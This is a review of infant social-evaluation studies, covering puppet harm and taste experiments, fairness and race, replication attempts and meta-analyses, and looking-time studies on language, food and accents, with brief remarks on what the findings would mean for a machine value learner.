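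Infants may think that the rabbit deserves to lose its ball, since there is some evidence that they take a victim's past behaviour into account. Hamlin and others found that infants prefer a character who mistreats a puppet that has harmed someone. In a later study, *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents*, infants looked longer at an antisocial act when the victim had earlier shared things out unfairly than when the victim had shared fairly. The difference disappeared when a harmless movement of an object replaced the antisocial act. The researchers think infants saw the act as fitting after the unfairness, but infants may simply pay more attention to characters that have behaved badly.

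The rabbit in the 2013 study, however, had done nothing wrong. The result can be explained as deserved punishment only if infants treat a different taste as an offence or expect someone different to behave badly. Adults and older children sometimes expect people who differ from them in trivial ways to behave badly, but a choice between two dogs does not show whether infants do.

Another possible explanation is that infants enjoy seeing the rabbit lose its ball. Adults often feel schadenfreude, or pleasure in the misfortune of people they dislike. If infants feel it too, they may like the harmer because they associate it with that pleasure. But the study compared which dog infants reached for afterwards, which does not show what they felt while they watched. Hamlin said she would not go so far as to claim that infants want the harm or enjoy it.

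The mildest explanation is that infants treat the enemy of their enemy as a friend. A dog that takes the rabbit's ball probably doesn't like the rabbit. If the infant doesn't like it either, the two have something in common. The infant may not care what happens to the rabbit and only use the theft to learn whom the dog likes. Hamlin described this on Science Friday as a strict social judgement about whom to befriend, and she also made the "enemy of my enemy" comparison in the National Science Foundation article. Wynn told the foundation that the results do not necessarily mean babies are born with a mean streak.

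On this explanation, infants in the 2013 study favoured a dog that agreed with them about rabbits, much as infants in the 2012 study favoured a puppet that agreed with them about crackers. Hamlin and her colleagues point out that it would be surprising if infants noticed shared tastes in food but not in friends. This would still be a similarity preference, and it could lead infants to prefer bad company. But it would not be a parochial bias in the sense of welcoming harm to others, because the harm would matter to infants only as evidence of what the dog thinks of the rabbit.

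The neutral puppet does not help us choose between these explanations. An infant has reason to prefer the harmer to the neutral puppet, and the neutral puppet to the helper, whether the infant thinks the rabbit deserves to lose its ball, enjoys seeing the rabbit lose it, or is looking for someone who also dislikes the rabbit.

Other experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If the rabbit lost its ball by accident, an infant who enjoys its misfortunes should show pleasure, while one who is looking for allies would learn nothing. If one dog turned its back on the rabbit but took nothing from it, an infant looking for allies should still favour that dog, even though it did no harm. To test whether infants see the harm as deserved punishment, researchers could vary the size of the loss and see whether infants turn against a harmer that goes too far.

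It also matters that the infants were choosing a companion, which Wynn and colleagues distinguish from deciding how to treat a particular individual. Most of their own evidence for infant bias concerns the choice of companion. In the 2013 study, infants could not take the ball themselves and had no chance to return it to the rabbit. An infant who reached for the harmer might still have helped the rabbit if it had been able to. The study shows whom infants approach after seeing harm, but not whether they would do harm or withhold help.

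The infants could also have made these choices without thinking in terms of groups, by forming an opinion of one rabbit and judging the dogs by how they treated it. Hamlin and her colleagues state that their results do not show infants sorting the puppets into lovers of crackers and lovers of beans, or into "individuals like me" and everyone else. The experiment therefore does not establish that infants saw the rabbit with the opposite taste as a member of an out-group. The researchers think it likely that noticing and preferring similarity is related to the group biases that emerge later, but they did not observe this link.

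The explanations have very different consequences for a designer who wants to copy human social tendencies into a machine. Pleasure in the misfortune of those who differ would be a term in the reward function, and would give the machine a reason to seek their harm. A tendency to trust those who share one's dislikes would be closer to a rule about whom to listen to. It could lead the machine to trust the wrong people, but would not by itself give it a reason to seek harm. If infants punish the rabbit because they expect someone different to behave badly, they are acting on a belief, which evidence of good behaviour could in principle correct.

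### Fair and unfair adults of different races

Researchers can control taste in food, but it rarely divides adults. Burns and Sommerville (2014), in *I pick you*, studied race, which does, using live actors instead of puppets. They showed white 15-month-olds two adults who each had four toys to share between two recipients. One adult gave each recipient two toys, while the other gave one recipient three toys and the second recipient one.

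The adults did not know which of them was fair. The researchers had packed the toys into covered containers beforehand, and the adults only pretended to share them out. The adults then looked down with their eyes closed while the recipients lifted the lids. This prevented the fair adult from acting more warmly towards the infant, which is a risk when people replace puppets.

Infants then had three chances to choose between the adults. They could take a toy from one adult's hand, take a toy that one of them had placed on the table, and approach one of them while both sat stacking blocks on opposite sides of the room. Each infant's score was

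fair-choice score = number of times it chose the fair adult / number of choices it made

so that random choices would give an average of 0.5.

In the first experiment, one adult shared toys fairly between two Asian recipients and another adult favoured one of them. When both adults were white, white infants preferred the fair one, with an average score of 0.72, well above chance. This is evidence that infants are not simply indifferent to outsiders. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* also found that infants prefer fair people, but it leaves open whether they see unfairness as morally wrong or only as unusual.

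When the fair adult was Asian and the unfair one was white, the average score fell to 0.57, which was not reliably above chance. Burns and Sommerville suggest that race and fairness had opposing effects on infants' choices. But an effect that is significant in one group and not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ. Chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time on a one-tailed test and about 14% on a two-tailed test. The researchers also excluded 18 infants, 14 of whom made no choice, and dropped four more from the main comparison for making too few choices.

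In the second experiment, one of the adults sharing out toys was white and the other Asian, and the same was true of the two recipients. The race of the adults made no reliable difference. On average, infants chose the fair adult 45% of the time when she was white and 55% of the time when she was Asian, so they chose the white adult about 45% of the time in both cases. As in Kinzler and Spelke's toy experiment, white infants showed no sign of preferring to deal with a white adult.

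Who had received the extra toys did seem to matter. Infants chose the fair adult more often when the unfair adult had favoured the Asian recipient (an average score of 0.59) than when the unfair adult had favoured the white recipient (0.42). The difference was in the same direction in all three kinds of choice. As in the puppet result, infants' judgement of the same behaviour seemed to depend on who gained and who lost by it.

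This evidence is weaker than the puppet result, in which 15 of 16 infants preferred the harmer to a neutral puppet. The comparison involved only 34 infants, and chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time on the researchers' one-tailed test, or just over 5% on a two-tailed test. Burns and Sommerville had also named in advance two patterns they would count as meaningful, one based on the race of the adults and one on the race of the recipients, which gave them two chances to find something. Infants chose the unfair adult slightly more often when she favoured the white recipient, but this was not reliably different from chance.

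Even if the difference is real, its cause is uncertain. The unfair adult who gave three toys to the Asian recipient also gave only one to the white recipient, so infants might have objected to either. Burns and Sommerville propose testing these separately by having an adult give more to one recipient without giving less to the other. They also suggest that infants may prefer an adult who favours people of the infant's race because that adult might favour them later. That would be self-interest based on race, not greater concern for the welfare of white people.

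Every infant in the study was white, so the results also cannot show whether infants favour recipients of their own race or simply favour white recipients. Burns and Sommerville expect Asian infants to show the opposite pattern, as some studies of which faces infants look at longest have found, but did not test any.

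## Repeat studies and pooled results: how far the puppet findings hold

Most of the puppet results come from small experiments by Hamlin, Wynn and their colleagues. Other researchers have since repeated the taste study and several of the helper studies, usually with weaker results.

### A repeat of the taste study

*Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants' Preference for Similar Others* describes a repeat study at the University of the Pacific in California with 44 infants aged 8 to 15 months. In the direct repeat, 12 of the infants chose a food before they watched the puppets, and six then chose the similar puppet. Another 12 followed the same steps, but their parents read a page about the purpose of the research before the infants chose a puppet. Two of these infants chose the similar one.

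The paper gives p = 0.225 for the first result (six out of 12) and p = 0.016 for the second (two out of 12). These appear to be the probabilities of getting exactly those counts by chance. The correct two-sided values are 1 and about 0.039. The lean towards the dissimilar puppet is therefore less striking than it would be at p = 0.016, and nobody had predicted it.

Twelve infants are also too few to rule out a modest preference. If r is the true share of infants who prefer the similar puppet, the probability that six or fewer out of 12 choose it is

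P(6 or fewer) = Σ C(12, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 6

This would happen about 0.6% of the time if r were 84%, as in Mahajan and Wynn's experiment, and about 21% of the time if r were 65%. The direct repeat is therefore evidence against a large preference but not against a modest one.

Adding the infants whose parents read the page makes the result look worse for the original finding. Even if r were 65%, a result of eight or fewer out of 24 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. But the added infants chose the similar puppet less often than chance would predict, which is odd whether or not infants have the preference. The researchers could not tell whether the parents' reading had affected these infants, so the direct repeat is the fairer test.

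The repeat also differed from the original in ways that might matter. The researchers tested 22 of these 24 infants at home, because many families could not travel to the laboratory. Their puppets said "I like that" without naming the food. This matched the description in the original paper, but in Mahajan and Wynn's own video the puppeteer names the food. Leaving out the name may have made the match harder to follow.

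The infants may also have had weaker food preferences, and any who chose an unfamiliar food at random had no preference for a puppet to share. Of the 24 parents, 19 said their child rarely or never ate graham crackers, and 13 said the same of green beans. Half of the infants picked crackers, compared with about three quarters in the original experiment.

### Side bias and parental cueing

In another experiment in the same paper, 20 infants watched the puppets before choosing a food, and each then chose between the puppets five times. The researchers varied which puppet was on which side. Fifteen infants reached to the same side at least four times, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. Three infants chose the similar puppet at least four times, about as many as expected by chance.

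A habit of reaching to one side does not create a false preference for the similar puppet, provided that researchers put it on the left for half of the infants. It does hide a real one. Suppose that a share s of infants reach to their favourite side regardless, and that the others choose the similar puppet at a rate q. The overall rate is then

r = s/2 + (1 − s) × q

If half of all infants chose a puppet by which side it was on, the expected share choosing the similar puppet could not exceed 75%, even if every other infant chose it. Mahajan and Wynn's 84% would require some luck even then.

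However, infants may be less likely to choose a puppet by its side when they choose only once. The researchers acknowledge that offering the same puppets repeatedly in quick succession may have encouraged infants to keep reaching to one side. In the direct repeat, they saw no clear pattern of side choices in the first three to five rounds, but 10 of the 12 infants kept mostly to one side over the next five. The repeated choices are therefore better evidence that infants tire of the game than that their first reach means nothing.

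The same researchers tested whether parents steer their infants' choices. They told 10 parents that their infant was about to make a private choice of food, and everyone except the experimenter closed their eyes. The experimenter rustled about without offering any food, then showed each parent a sheet recording that the infant had picked graham crackers. If parents were steering, infants should have favoured the puppet that liked crackers, but only three of the 10 did.

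The other parents read a page from the website of Wynn's laboratory at Yale, which explained that the studies test whether babies prefer those who are like them. As the results above show, this did not make infants more likely to choose the similar puppet. Afterwards, all 24 parents in that experiment remembered which food their infant had chosen, but only eight could identify the puppet that shared the infant's taste, so most could hardly have steered their infant towards it.

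With so few infants, a weak influence from parents is still possible. Parents in the original experiment may also have found the match easier to follow if the puppets named the foods. The researchers point out that parents kept their eyes open in the 2007 hill study, where 26 of 28 infants chose the helper, and that typically only 60% to 72% did so in later studies with stricter precautions. But in Hamlin's 2015 study, parents closed their eyes during the choice, and infants who watched the original films still strongly preferred the helper.

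### Helpers and hinderers in other laboratories

Researchers have repeated the helper studies more often than the taste study. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015), Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues repeated a study that used a live show in which a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside. A second puppet helps it lift the lid, and a third slams the lid shut. In the original study, 12 of 16 nine-month-olds chose the helper. In Hungary, 15 of 24 chose the helper in the first attempt and 12 of 24 in the second, which used a new team and detailed advice from Hamlin.

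Hamlin noticed that the timing differed between her show and the Hungarian ones. In hers, the puppet that wanted the toy jumped off the box about a second after the lid slammed, paused, and only later put its head down, as if giving up. The Hungarian shows went through this sequence faster, so infants might have thought the slam had knocked the puppet over. Salvadori and colleagues accept that such details could matter, but note that nobody had identified them as necessary beforehand. If such a small change in timing can remove the preference, the preference is also a poor guide to how infants judge people in everyday life.

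Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animations of the hill story from Hamlin's laboratory to make differences in the show less likely. They sent her videos of 24 practice sessions and began the experiment only after she confirmed that their procedure was close enough. The journal agreed to publish the study before seeing the results. Half of the infants, 16 out of 32, chose the helper.

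Hamlin's laboratory had mixed results with the same animations. In its tests, 23 of 32 older infants, 21 of 32 eight-month-olds and 15 of 32 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Overall, 61% did, far below the 93% in the 2007 study.

More recent repeats of the box show also found small differences. *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of repeat studies, lists one from 2018 with a mixed result. The sample registered in advance showed no reliable preference, but one appeared when the analysis included every infant who saw the show. *Do 9-month-old infants prefer prosocial others?* (Rimol, Pfuhl and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat in Norway and Java. In both places, slightly more than half of the infants chose the helper, which was not reliably different from chance.

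Together, 58 of the 102 Hungarian, Norwegian and Javanese infants (57%) made the predicted choice. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 20% of the time, but the result also fits a true preference of around 64%. These repeats rule out a preference as strong as the original 75%, but leave open whether there is a weaker one.

The largest repeat is ManyBabies 4, part of a series in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 in the analysis. Some infants watched a character being helped or hindered on a hill. Others watched the same kinds of push applied to an inanimate object, to check whether infants simply like things that push upwards.

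In the social version, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In the nonsocial version, 55.85% chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. The percentages are consistent with 149 out of 302 infants and 148 out of 265. The margin of error for the social version is about six percentage points either way, so a true preference for the helper much above 55% would be hard to reconcile with the result.

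| Repeat | Show | Age | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvadori and colleagues, first attempt | Box | 9 months | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Salvadori and colleagues, second attempt | Box | 9 months | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | Animated hill | 15 months | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Rimol and colleagues, Norway | Box | 9 months | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Rimol and colleagues, Java | Box | 9 months | 17 of 30 (57%) |
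| Lucca and colleagues, social version | Filmed hill | 5.5 to 10.5 months | 149 of 302 (49%) |

### Could film, age or exclusions explain the large null result?

One possible defence is that infants learn less from films than from live puppets, and some of the pooled analyses below support this. But ManyBabies4, the project's website, describes the study as mainly a repeat of Hamlin's 2015 version, which used films and found a strong preference. It also lists Hamlin among the researchers. Film may well weaken the preference, but that can't explain why the same kind of film produced a strong preference in one laboratory and not across 37. Either the 2015 result was partly luck or it depended on something the other laboratories did not reproduce.

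ManyBabies 4 covered the same ages as the 2007 study, so age cannot explain the difference in their results either. Lucca and colleagues allow that the preference may develop later than previously thought. Schlingloff and colleagues' result at 15 months counts against this, at least for the animated hill.

The analysis excluded 451 infants, or 44% of those tested, a high rate but a normal one for this method. Salvadori and colleagues also excluded 44% (38 of 86 infants). The exclusions could have hidden a preference only if the excluded infants favoured the helper more than the others did, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

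Infants might also have failed to learn which character was which. The published paper seemed to offer some support for this, reporting that infants who had habituated were more likely to choose the helper or the upward pusher than infants who had not (53.29% against 49.21%). *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) withdraws that result. The researchers had coded the two versions in a way that made their statistic describe only infants who saw the inanimate object. After recoding, they found no overall effect of habituation, although the data only slightly favour there being none. The main percentages and the study's conclusions did not change.

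### What the pooled results add

A single repeat study is often too small to be conclusive, so researchers also combine results in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise studies. *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018) combined 61 results from 1,244 infants and toddlers. The studies included shows about helping, sharing fairly and giving things back. About 68% of infants chose the kinder character, with a margin of error of four percentage points.

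Margoni and Surian warn that this estimate may be too high. On average, 70% of infants chose the helper in published studies and 64% in unpublished ones. They also found signs of missing results among experiments with 16 infants, a common size in this field. In an experiment that small, at least 12 infants must choose the helper for the result to pass a one-tailed test. If the true rate were 68%, only about 38% of such experiments would pass. A long run of successful experiments with 16 infants would therefore suggest that some unsuccessful ones had gone unreported.

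Hamlin and her collaborators produced 30 of the 61 results, and Schlingloff and colleagues note that these tended to show larger effects than results from independent laboratories. This need not mean anyone did anything wrong. Salvadori and colleagues suggest that experienced teams may pass on important details informally and never publish them. The University of the Pacific researchers suspect subtle cues from parents or experimenters, or flexible decisions about when to stop collecting data. The pooled figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

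Later analyses reach different averages. Tan's online analysis, *Prosocial evaluation* (2024), added studies up to 2023 and found that 58% of infants chose the kinder character in tests of reaching or helping. In these data, studies from Hamlin's laboratory only tended to show larger effects. Tan found no reliable link between a study's results and how many infants it excluded for choosing neither character or both. An experiment would need about 224 infants for an 80% chance of detecting a preference as small as 58%, many times more than most of these studies had.

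*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a larger update, combined 181 results from 4,036 infants and arrived at 64%. It includes tests of where infants look as well as what they reach for. Larger studies found smaller effects. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, but the analysis found no evidence of publication bias. Researchers running small studies may also use better shows. Both this update and Tan's analysis found that results differed between live shows and films, with larger effects for live shows in Tan's data. Margoni and Surian had found no such difference.

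An average of 64% and a result of 49% in the largest experiment are less contradictory than they look, because the average covers very different shows. Schlingloff and colleagues give Margoni and Surian's estimates by type of show:

- giving an object back or taking it away: 77% chose the kinder character
- sharing fairly or unfairly: 69%
- helping or hindering someone: 63%

For the filmed hill show, ManyBabies 4 should outweigh the earlier, smaller experiments, so there is little or no preference at these ages. A preference seems more likely in live shows about giving and taking, though it is probably weaker than the first experiments found.

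### What this means for the harm study

The harm study also relied on a single reach, but it used a live show about giving back or taking a ball, the type with the best pooled results. Schlingloff and colleagues describe two independent studies that used the ball show. One found that children aged one to three preferred the kinder puppet, and the other found a weaker preference at 15 to 18 months but none in younger infants. The doubts raised by ManyBabies 4 therefore apply more to the harm study's nine-month-olds than to its 14-month-olds, whose results were already much stronger.

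The repeat of the taste study raises a more direct problem. The dogs' behaviour could affect the two groups of infants differently only if infants noticed and cared whether the rabbit shared their taste, and the University of the Pacific infants gave no sign of caring whether a puppet did. However, most of them were younger than 14 months, and a theft may make infants pay more attention to the rabbit than a tasting does.

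Chance alone is also a poor explanation for the unanimous choices of the 14-month-olds. If the rabbit's taste made no difference, the two groups of eight would make completely opposite choices, in either direction, about once in 6,400 experiments. Side bias makes the result harder to explain, because if half of the infants had reached to a favourite side regardless of which puppet was there, all 16 would have fitted the pattern at most 1% of the time.

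The University of the Pacific researchers list the harm study among those that don't explain how the sample size was chosen in advance. If researchers can stop collecting data whenever the results look good, they will get more false positives than their statistics imply. Stopping early probably could not by itself produce a split as extreme as the one at 14 months, but it could exaggerate a smaller effect. So could the many exclusions in the second experiment.

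The repeats above all tested responses to helpers or shared tastes, and none re-ran the harm study, so they support or challenge its main finding only indirectly. The true effect is probably smaller than the original numbers suggest, because small experiments with striking results tend to overestimate effects. If 64% of infants preferred the helper when the rabbit shared their taste, and 64% preferred the harmer when the rabbit did not, a repeat would need about 50 infants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reversal. That is at least three times as many as in the original groups.

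## Looking-time tests of what infants expect and whom they dislike

The harm study tested whom infants approach. Other experiments test what infants expect people to do, including whether they expect people to favour their own group. Expecting favouritism is different from practising it. A teacher may expect parents at a school play to clap hardest for their own children without preferring any of the children herself. Her expectation is a belief about the parents that could be right or wrong, whereas favouring a child would be her own evaluation and would affect how she treated the children.

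A value learner might need the kind of knowledge the teacher has. Suppose it watches a girl give her last two biscuits to a teammate and none to another child. She may dislike the other child, or she may just be looking after her team. How strongly the gift points to dislike depends on this ratio:

P(favours teammate | dislikes the other child) / P(favours teammate | does not dislike the other child)

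Suppose, using invented figures, that girls who dislike the other child would make this gift 95% of the time. If the learner assumes that other girls would make it only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5 and the gift is strong evidence of dislike. But if the learner knows that most people look after their teammates when there isn't enough for everyone, it might raise that 10% to 80%. The ratio is then about 1.2, and the gift is only very weak evidence of dislike.

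### Help and sharing within a group

By the middle of their second year, infants seem to expect people to help members of their own group. Jin and Baillargeon (2017), in *Infants possess an abstract expectation of ingroup support*, showed 17-month-olds unfamiliar women. Made-up labels identified the women as belonging to the same group or to different groups, or left their groups unclear. One woman then needed help, and another either helped or ignored her. When the two belonged to the same group, infants looked longer if the second woman ignored the first than if she helped. In the other cases, they looked about equally long at both endings. Jin and Baillargeon conclude that infants expect help within a group and treat it as optional elsewhere.

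The infants belonged to none of these groups, so a preference for their own group can't explain the result. They also didn't seem to expect women from different groups to be unkind to each other, since they would then have looked longer when one woman helped another.

Younger infants may have a similar expectation, but they may not treat everyone who looks alike as a group. In *Early Reasoning About Similarity and In-Group Support*, 12-month-olds expected two people in the same unfamiliar outfit to favour each other, but no longer expected this if one of the outfits served a practical purpose. Infants therefore appear to consider why people look alike.

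Loyalty can conflict with fairness, which infants also seem to expect. *If resources are scarce infants choose ingroup support over fairness* (Bownds, 2018) quotes the summary of an experiment by Bian, Sloane and Baillargeon with children aged one and a half and two and a half. The children watched a puppet with items to hand out to two others, one from its own group and one from another. They expected the puppet to be fair when there were as many items as puppets, but to favour its own group when there were fewer. The lead researcher told Stanford's news service, in *When resources are limited, infants will favor group loyalty over fairness*, that this was evidence that principles of fairness and ingroup support guide infants' reasoning.

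That headline is misleading because the children only watched a puppet hand things out and didn't favour anyone themselves. The result would help a value learner because it specifies when people are likely to show favouritism. A later study by Bian and Baillargeon adds another condition. Two-year-olds expected group loyalty to come before personal preferences when outsiders were present, as Steimer reported for the University of Chicago.

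It is unclear whether these expectations are "principles" in a moral sense. Children might look longer at disloyalty because it is unusual or because they think it is wrong, and looking time alone cannot distinguish the two. If they do think it is wrong, they are evaluating it, and the distinction between expecting and endorsing is less clear than in the school play example. But even a child who thinks that everyone should support their own group need not favour any particular group. A machine with that rule would approve of loyalty in every group. The rule could still be a bad one, but it would not by itself make the machine care less about outsiders.

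### Shared language, friendship and food

Infants also use language to predict who will get along. *Preverbal Infants Infer Third-Party Social Relationships Based on Language* (Liberman, Woodward and Kinzler, 2017) tested 48 nine-month-olds from homes where people spoke only English. The infants watched two bilingual actors sit side by side and take turns talking to the camera. Depending on the infants' group, both actors spoke English, both spoke Spanish, or each spoke a different language. The actors then either smiled and waved at each other or turned away with crossed arms and a "hmph". The researchers timed how long the infants looked at the still picture that followed.

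| Languages the actors spoke | Looking after the friendly ending | Looking after the unfriendly ending | Infants who looked longer after the unfriendly ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and English | 8.5 seconds | 10.4 seconds | 14 of 16 |
| English and Spanish | 17.0 seconds | 10.0 seconds | 1 of 16 |
| Spanish and Spanish | 10.8 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 10 of 16 |

Infants were evidently surprised when speakers of different languages were friendly to each other. Unlike the infants in Jin and Baillargeon's experiment, they seem to have expected some coolness between groups. However, as Liberman and colleagues mention, they may simply have thought that two people without a common language would struggle to communicate, which involves no hostility.

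The infants who heard only Spanish showed no clear expectation. Their responses differed reliably from those of the infants who heard both languages, so the presence of Spanish alone cannot explain why friendliness seemed odd to the group that heard both. But the result only indirectly supports the idea that infants expect any two people who share a language to be friends.

A related experiment on food gives stronger support. In *Early emerging system for reasoning about the social nature of food* (Liberman, Woodward and colleagues, 2016), 48 eleven-month-olds from English-speaking homes heard two actors speak and then saw one enjoy a food. The other actor later showed dislike for either that food or a new one. If infants expected the two actors to have the same tastes, they should look longer at the disagreement. When the actors shared a language, 25 of 32 infants did, and the average difference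 in looking time was reliable whether that language was English or Spanish. When the actors spoke different languages, 14 of 16 looked longer at the reaction to the new food.

The Spanish result matters most here because these infants had no Spanish-speaking group of their own to favour, yet they expected two Spanish speakers to agree about food. This is a belief about how tastes vary between groups, and infants can apply it to groups they know nothing about.

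The expectation also depended on infants' experience and on what the actors disliked. Among 16 infants from multilingual homes, 15 looked longer at the disagreement even when the actors spoke different languages. In another experiment, infants watched two actors snub each other before one of them expressed disgust at a food. Fifteen of the 16 infants then looked longer when the other actor liked that food than when she liked a new one. Infants did not show this pattern when the actors disliked an empty bowl. The researchers suggest that infants treat disgust at a food as a warning for everyone, because a food that harms one person may harm another.

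Infants also make the reverse inference, from shared tastes to friendship. UChicago News' *Infants show ability to tell friends from foes* describes an experiment in which 64 nine-month-olds watched two adults react to the same foods, either alike or differently. Infants expected adults with the same reactions to be friendlier to each other. Liberman and colleagues later reported the same at five to six months. *Origins of Homophily In Infants* (Cho, Depew and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed their data and confirmed that, at that age, the effect appeared only if the two actors sat together while they gave their opinions. When each actor appeared in a separate film, the younger infants had no reliable expectation, though 14-month-olds did. The youngest infants may therefore rely partly on seeing people together. Cho and colleagues checked the original statistics but didn't test any new infants.

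These findings seem to conflict with *Infants Do Not Reliably Track When Bilingual Speakers Switch Languages*, in which infants of 7 to 10 months failed to notice when two speakers swapped languages. But to notice a swap, an infant has to remember who spoke which language, whereas predicting friendship may only require noticing whether the two people sounded alike.

### Liking the familiar without disliking the foreign

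None of these experiments shows how infants feel about people from another group. The tests in which infants took toys from native speakers don't either, because those tests could not separate liking from disliking. Pun and colleagues tried to measure the two separately in six experiments with 456 infants in Vancouver.

The researchers relied on the idea that infants get used to a sequence faster if its parts match. They showed each infant one kind of sequence repeatedly and counted how many showings the infant needed to get used to it. Infants who like English speakers should get used to a sequence quickly when it pairs an English speaker with something pleasant, and infants who dislike French speakers should do so when it pairs a French speaker with something unpleasant.

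In the first experiment, 96 infants aged 6 to 12 months watched a puppet that spoke English or French and then either gave a ball back or ran off with it. The other experiments tested infants aged roughly 8 to 17 months, and all but one of these experiments alternated a talking puppet with pictures. Each group had 24 infants, and none of those who heard French had any experience of it.

| What the infants saw with the speaker | English: average showings needed | French: average showings needed | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
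|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the ball back | 7.04 | 9.46 | 0.2% |
| Fruit | 12.08 | 19.67 | under 0.1% |
| Smiling faces | 15.21 | 18.67 | 1.8% |
| Taking the ball | 8.50 | 8.17 | 61% |
| Spiders | 15.25 | 16.46 | 48% |
| Broken toys and dishes | 17.29 | 16.88 | 82% |

The upper three rows are evidence that infants like English speakers. In the lower three, infants got used to unpleasant things no faster with French speakers than with English speakers. Pun and colleagues conclude that infants evaluate familiar speakers positively without evaluating unfamiliar ones negatively.

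The one experiment that used only pictures tested whether the method could detect a negative match at all. Infants tired of spiders alternating with broken objects after 10 showings on average, but of fruit alternating with broken objects after 13.71, so they apparently treated spiders and broken objects as alike. Another experiment paired the speakers with familiar vehicles or strange machine parts and found no sign that infants simply tire faster of familiar combinations.

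The evidence against dislike is still weaker than the evidence for liking. Infants in the French groups got used to the theft 1.29 showings sooner than to the return of the ball, and to spiders 3.21 showings sooner than to fruit. Chance would produce gaps that large about 11% and 7% of the time, so neither is significant. But the gaps for English speakers, in the opposite direction, were about the same size, at 1.46 and 3.17 showings, and those were significant. If the two French results are combined by a standard method, chance would produce a result that strong about 1.6% of the time.

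Pun and colleagues mention both trends and argue that they tested enough infants to detect a dislike, but that is true only if the dislike is strong. With 24 infants in each group, a real gap of half a standard deviation would reach significance only about 40% of the time. The study also left out infants who had not lost interest after 30 showings, including 33 in the experiment with fruit and spiders. Because the study measured how many showings infants took to lose interest, this removed the slowest infants and may have distorted the averages.

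The direct comparisons between English and French therefore suggest that infants don't dislike unfamiliar speakers, though the comparisons within French could reflect a mild dislike. Infants clearly like familiar speakers, and any dislike of unfamiliar ones is probably weak.

Research on race has produced a different answer. Pun and colleagues describe another team's finding that nine-month-olds looked longer when happy music accompanied faces of their own race and when sad music accompanied faces of another race. That team took longer looking as a sign that the face and the music matched. Pun and colleagues use nearly the opposite rule, treating a faster loss of interest as a sign of a match, and they doubt that total looking time in the music study shows what infants feel about either race. Their rule has more support because they tested it on spiders, fruit and broken objects, but the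 disagreement shows how much these conclusions depend on assumptions about why infants look.

### How this fits with the harm study

If infants don't dislike people who speak a foreign language, it is puzzling that 14-month-olds preferred a dog that stole from a rabbit whose tastes differed from theirs. One likely reason is that the rabbit had rejected the food the infant had just chosen, while the French speaker had done nothing to contradict the infant. Infants may be neutral towards strangers but cooler towards someone who openly disagrees with them.

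The rabbit was also one individual, whereas Pun and colleagues were trying to measure feelings about a language group. They point out that infants can judge individuals negatively from a very early age and may only later extend such judgements to groups. However, each infant in their experiments saw only a few puppets, so the infants may have been judging those puppets rather than French speakers as a group.

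The two studies also measured different things. Pun and colleagues tested what infants associate with the speaker, while the harm study tested whom infants preferred after a theft. An infant looking for allies could choose the thief because the thief seems to share the infant's opinion of the rabbit. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) reports that infants take helping as a sign of how much one character cares about another, which makes this explanation more plausible. Infants may likewise treat the theft as information about the dog's relationship with the rabbit.

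Age is a less convincing explanation. The harm study's clearest results came from 14-month-olds, who were older than most of the infants in Vancouver, but Pun and colleagues found no sign that their own results changed with age. Repeating the harm study with a target that speaks a foreign language and has expressed no tastes would be a more direct test. If infants still preferred the thief to the helper, the target's unfamiliarity alone would be enough to produce that preference.

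In *Do Infants Attribute Moral Traits?*, 14-month-olds expected a character that had helped someone to share things fairly, but had no clear expectation about whether a character that had hindered someone would do so. The researchers suggest that infants may hold back from expecting bad behaviour. This fits Jin and Baillargeon's finding that infants treat help between groups as optional, but in both cases infants might have had a negative expectation too weak for the test to detect.

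### Accents and blame for distress

In a more recent experiment, *Preliminary Evidence that Infants and Children Use Accents to Inform Relational Expectations* (2025), Lopez Flores, Steele and colleagues appeared to find infants blaming an outsider. They built on *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions* (2024), in which 12-month-olds expected someone who had imitated a character to respond to that character's distress. Lopez Flores and colleagues predicted that infants would also expect characters who share an accent to respond to each other's distress.

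Researchers tested 39 infants aged 13 to 18 months over video chat, all from English-speaking homes. Each infant saw two shows with three blob-like characters who spoke English. The main character shared an accent with only one of the other two. Its accent was American in one show and Chinese in the other. In each show the main character then cried, and the researchers recorded which of the other two the infant looked at first.

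The researchers' preregistered prediction failed. Infants looked first at the character who shared the crying character's accent in only 30 of 76 cases. In an unplanned analysis, they examined each show separately. When the crying character had an American accent, infants looked first at the Chinese-accented character in 26 of 37 cases, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. When the crying character had a Chinese accent, infants looked first at the character with the same accent in 19 of 39 cases, about half.

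Lopez Flores and colleagues suggest that infants may have thought the outsider had caused the distress. They argue that interest in an unfamiliar accent alone would have drawn infants to the Chinese-accented character in both shows. But they also suggest that infants might not have blamed anyone, and might have been drawn both to an unfamiliar accent and to the character who sounded different from the other two. In the American show, one character had both features. In the Chinese show, different characters had them, so their effects could have cancelled out.

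The contrast between the shows is also not very secure. If each first look is treated as independent, a difference that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Infants also had to remember which of three characters had spoken with which accent, and even older children can lose track of such details. In *How Do Similarity Cues Shape Children's Social Preference Inferences?* (2026), children who watched 40-second scenes with three actors were more likely to predict a friendship if they had correctly identified which actors shared tastes.

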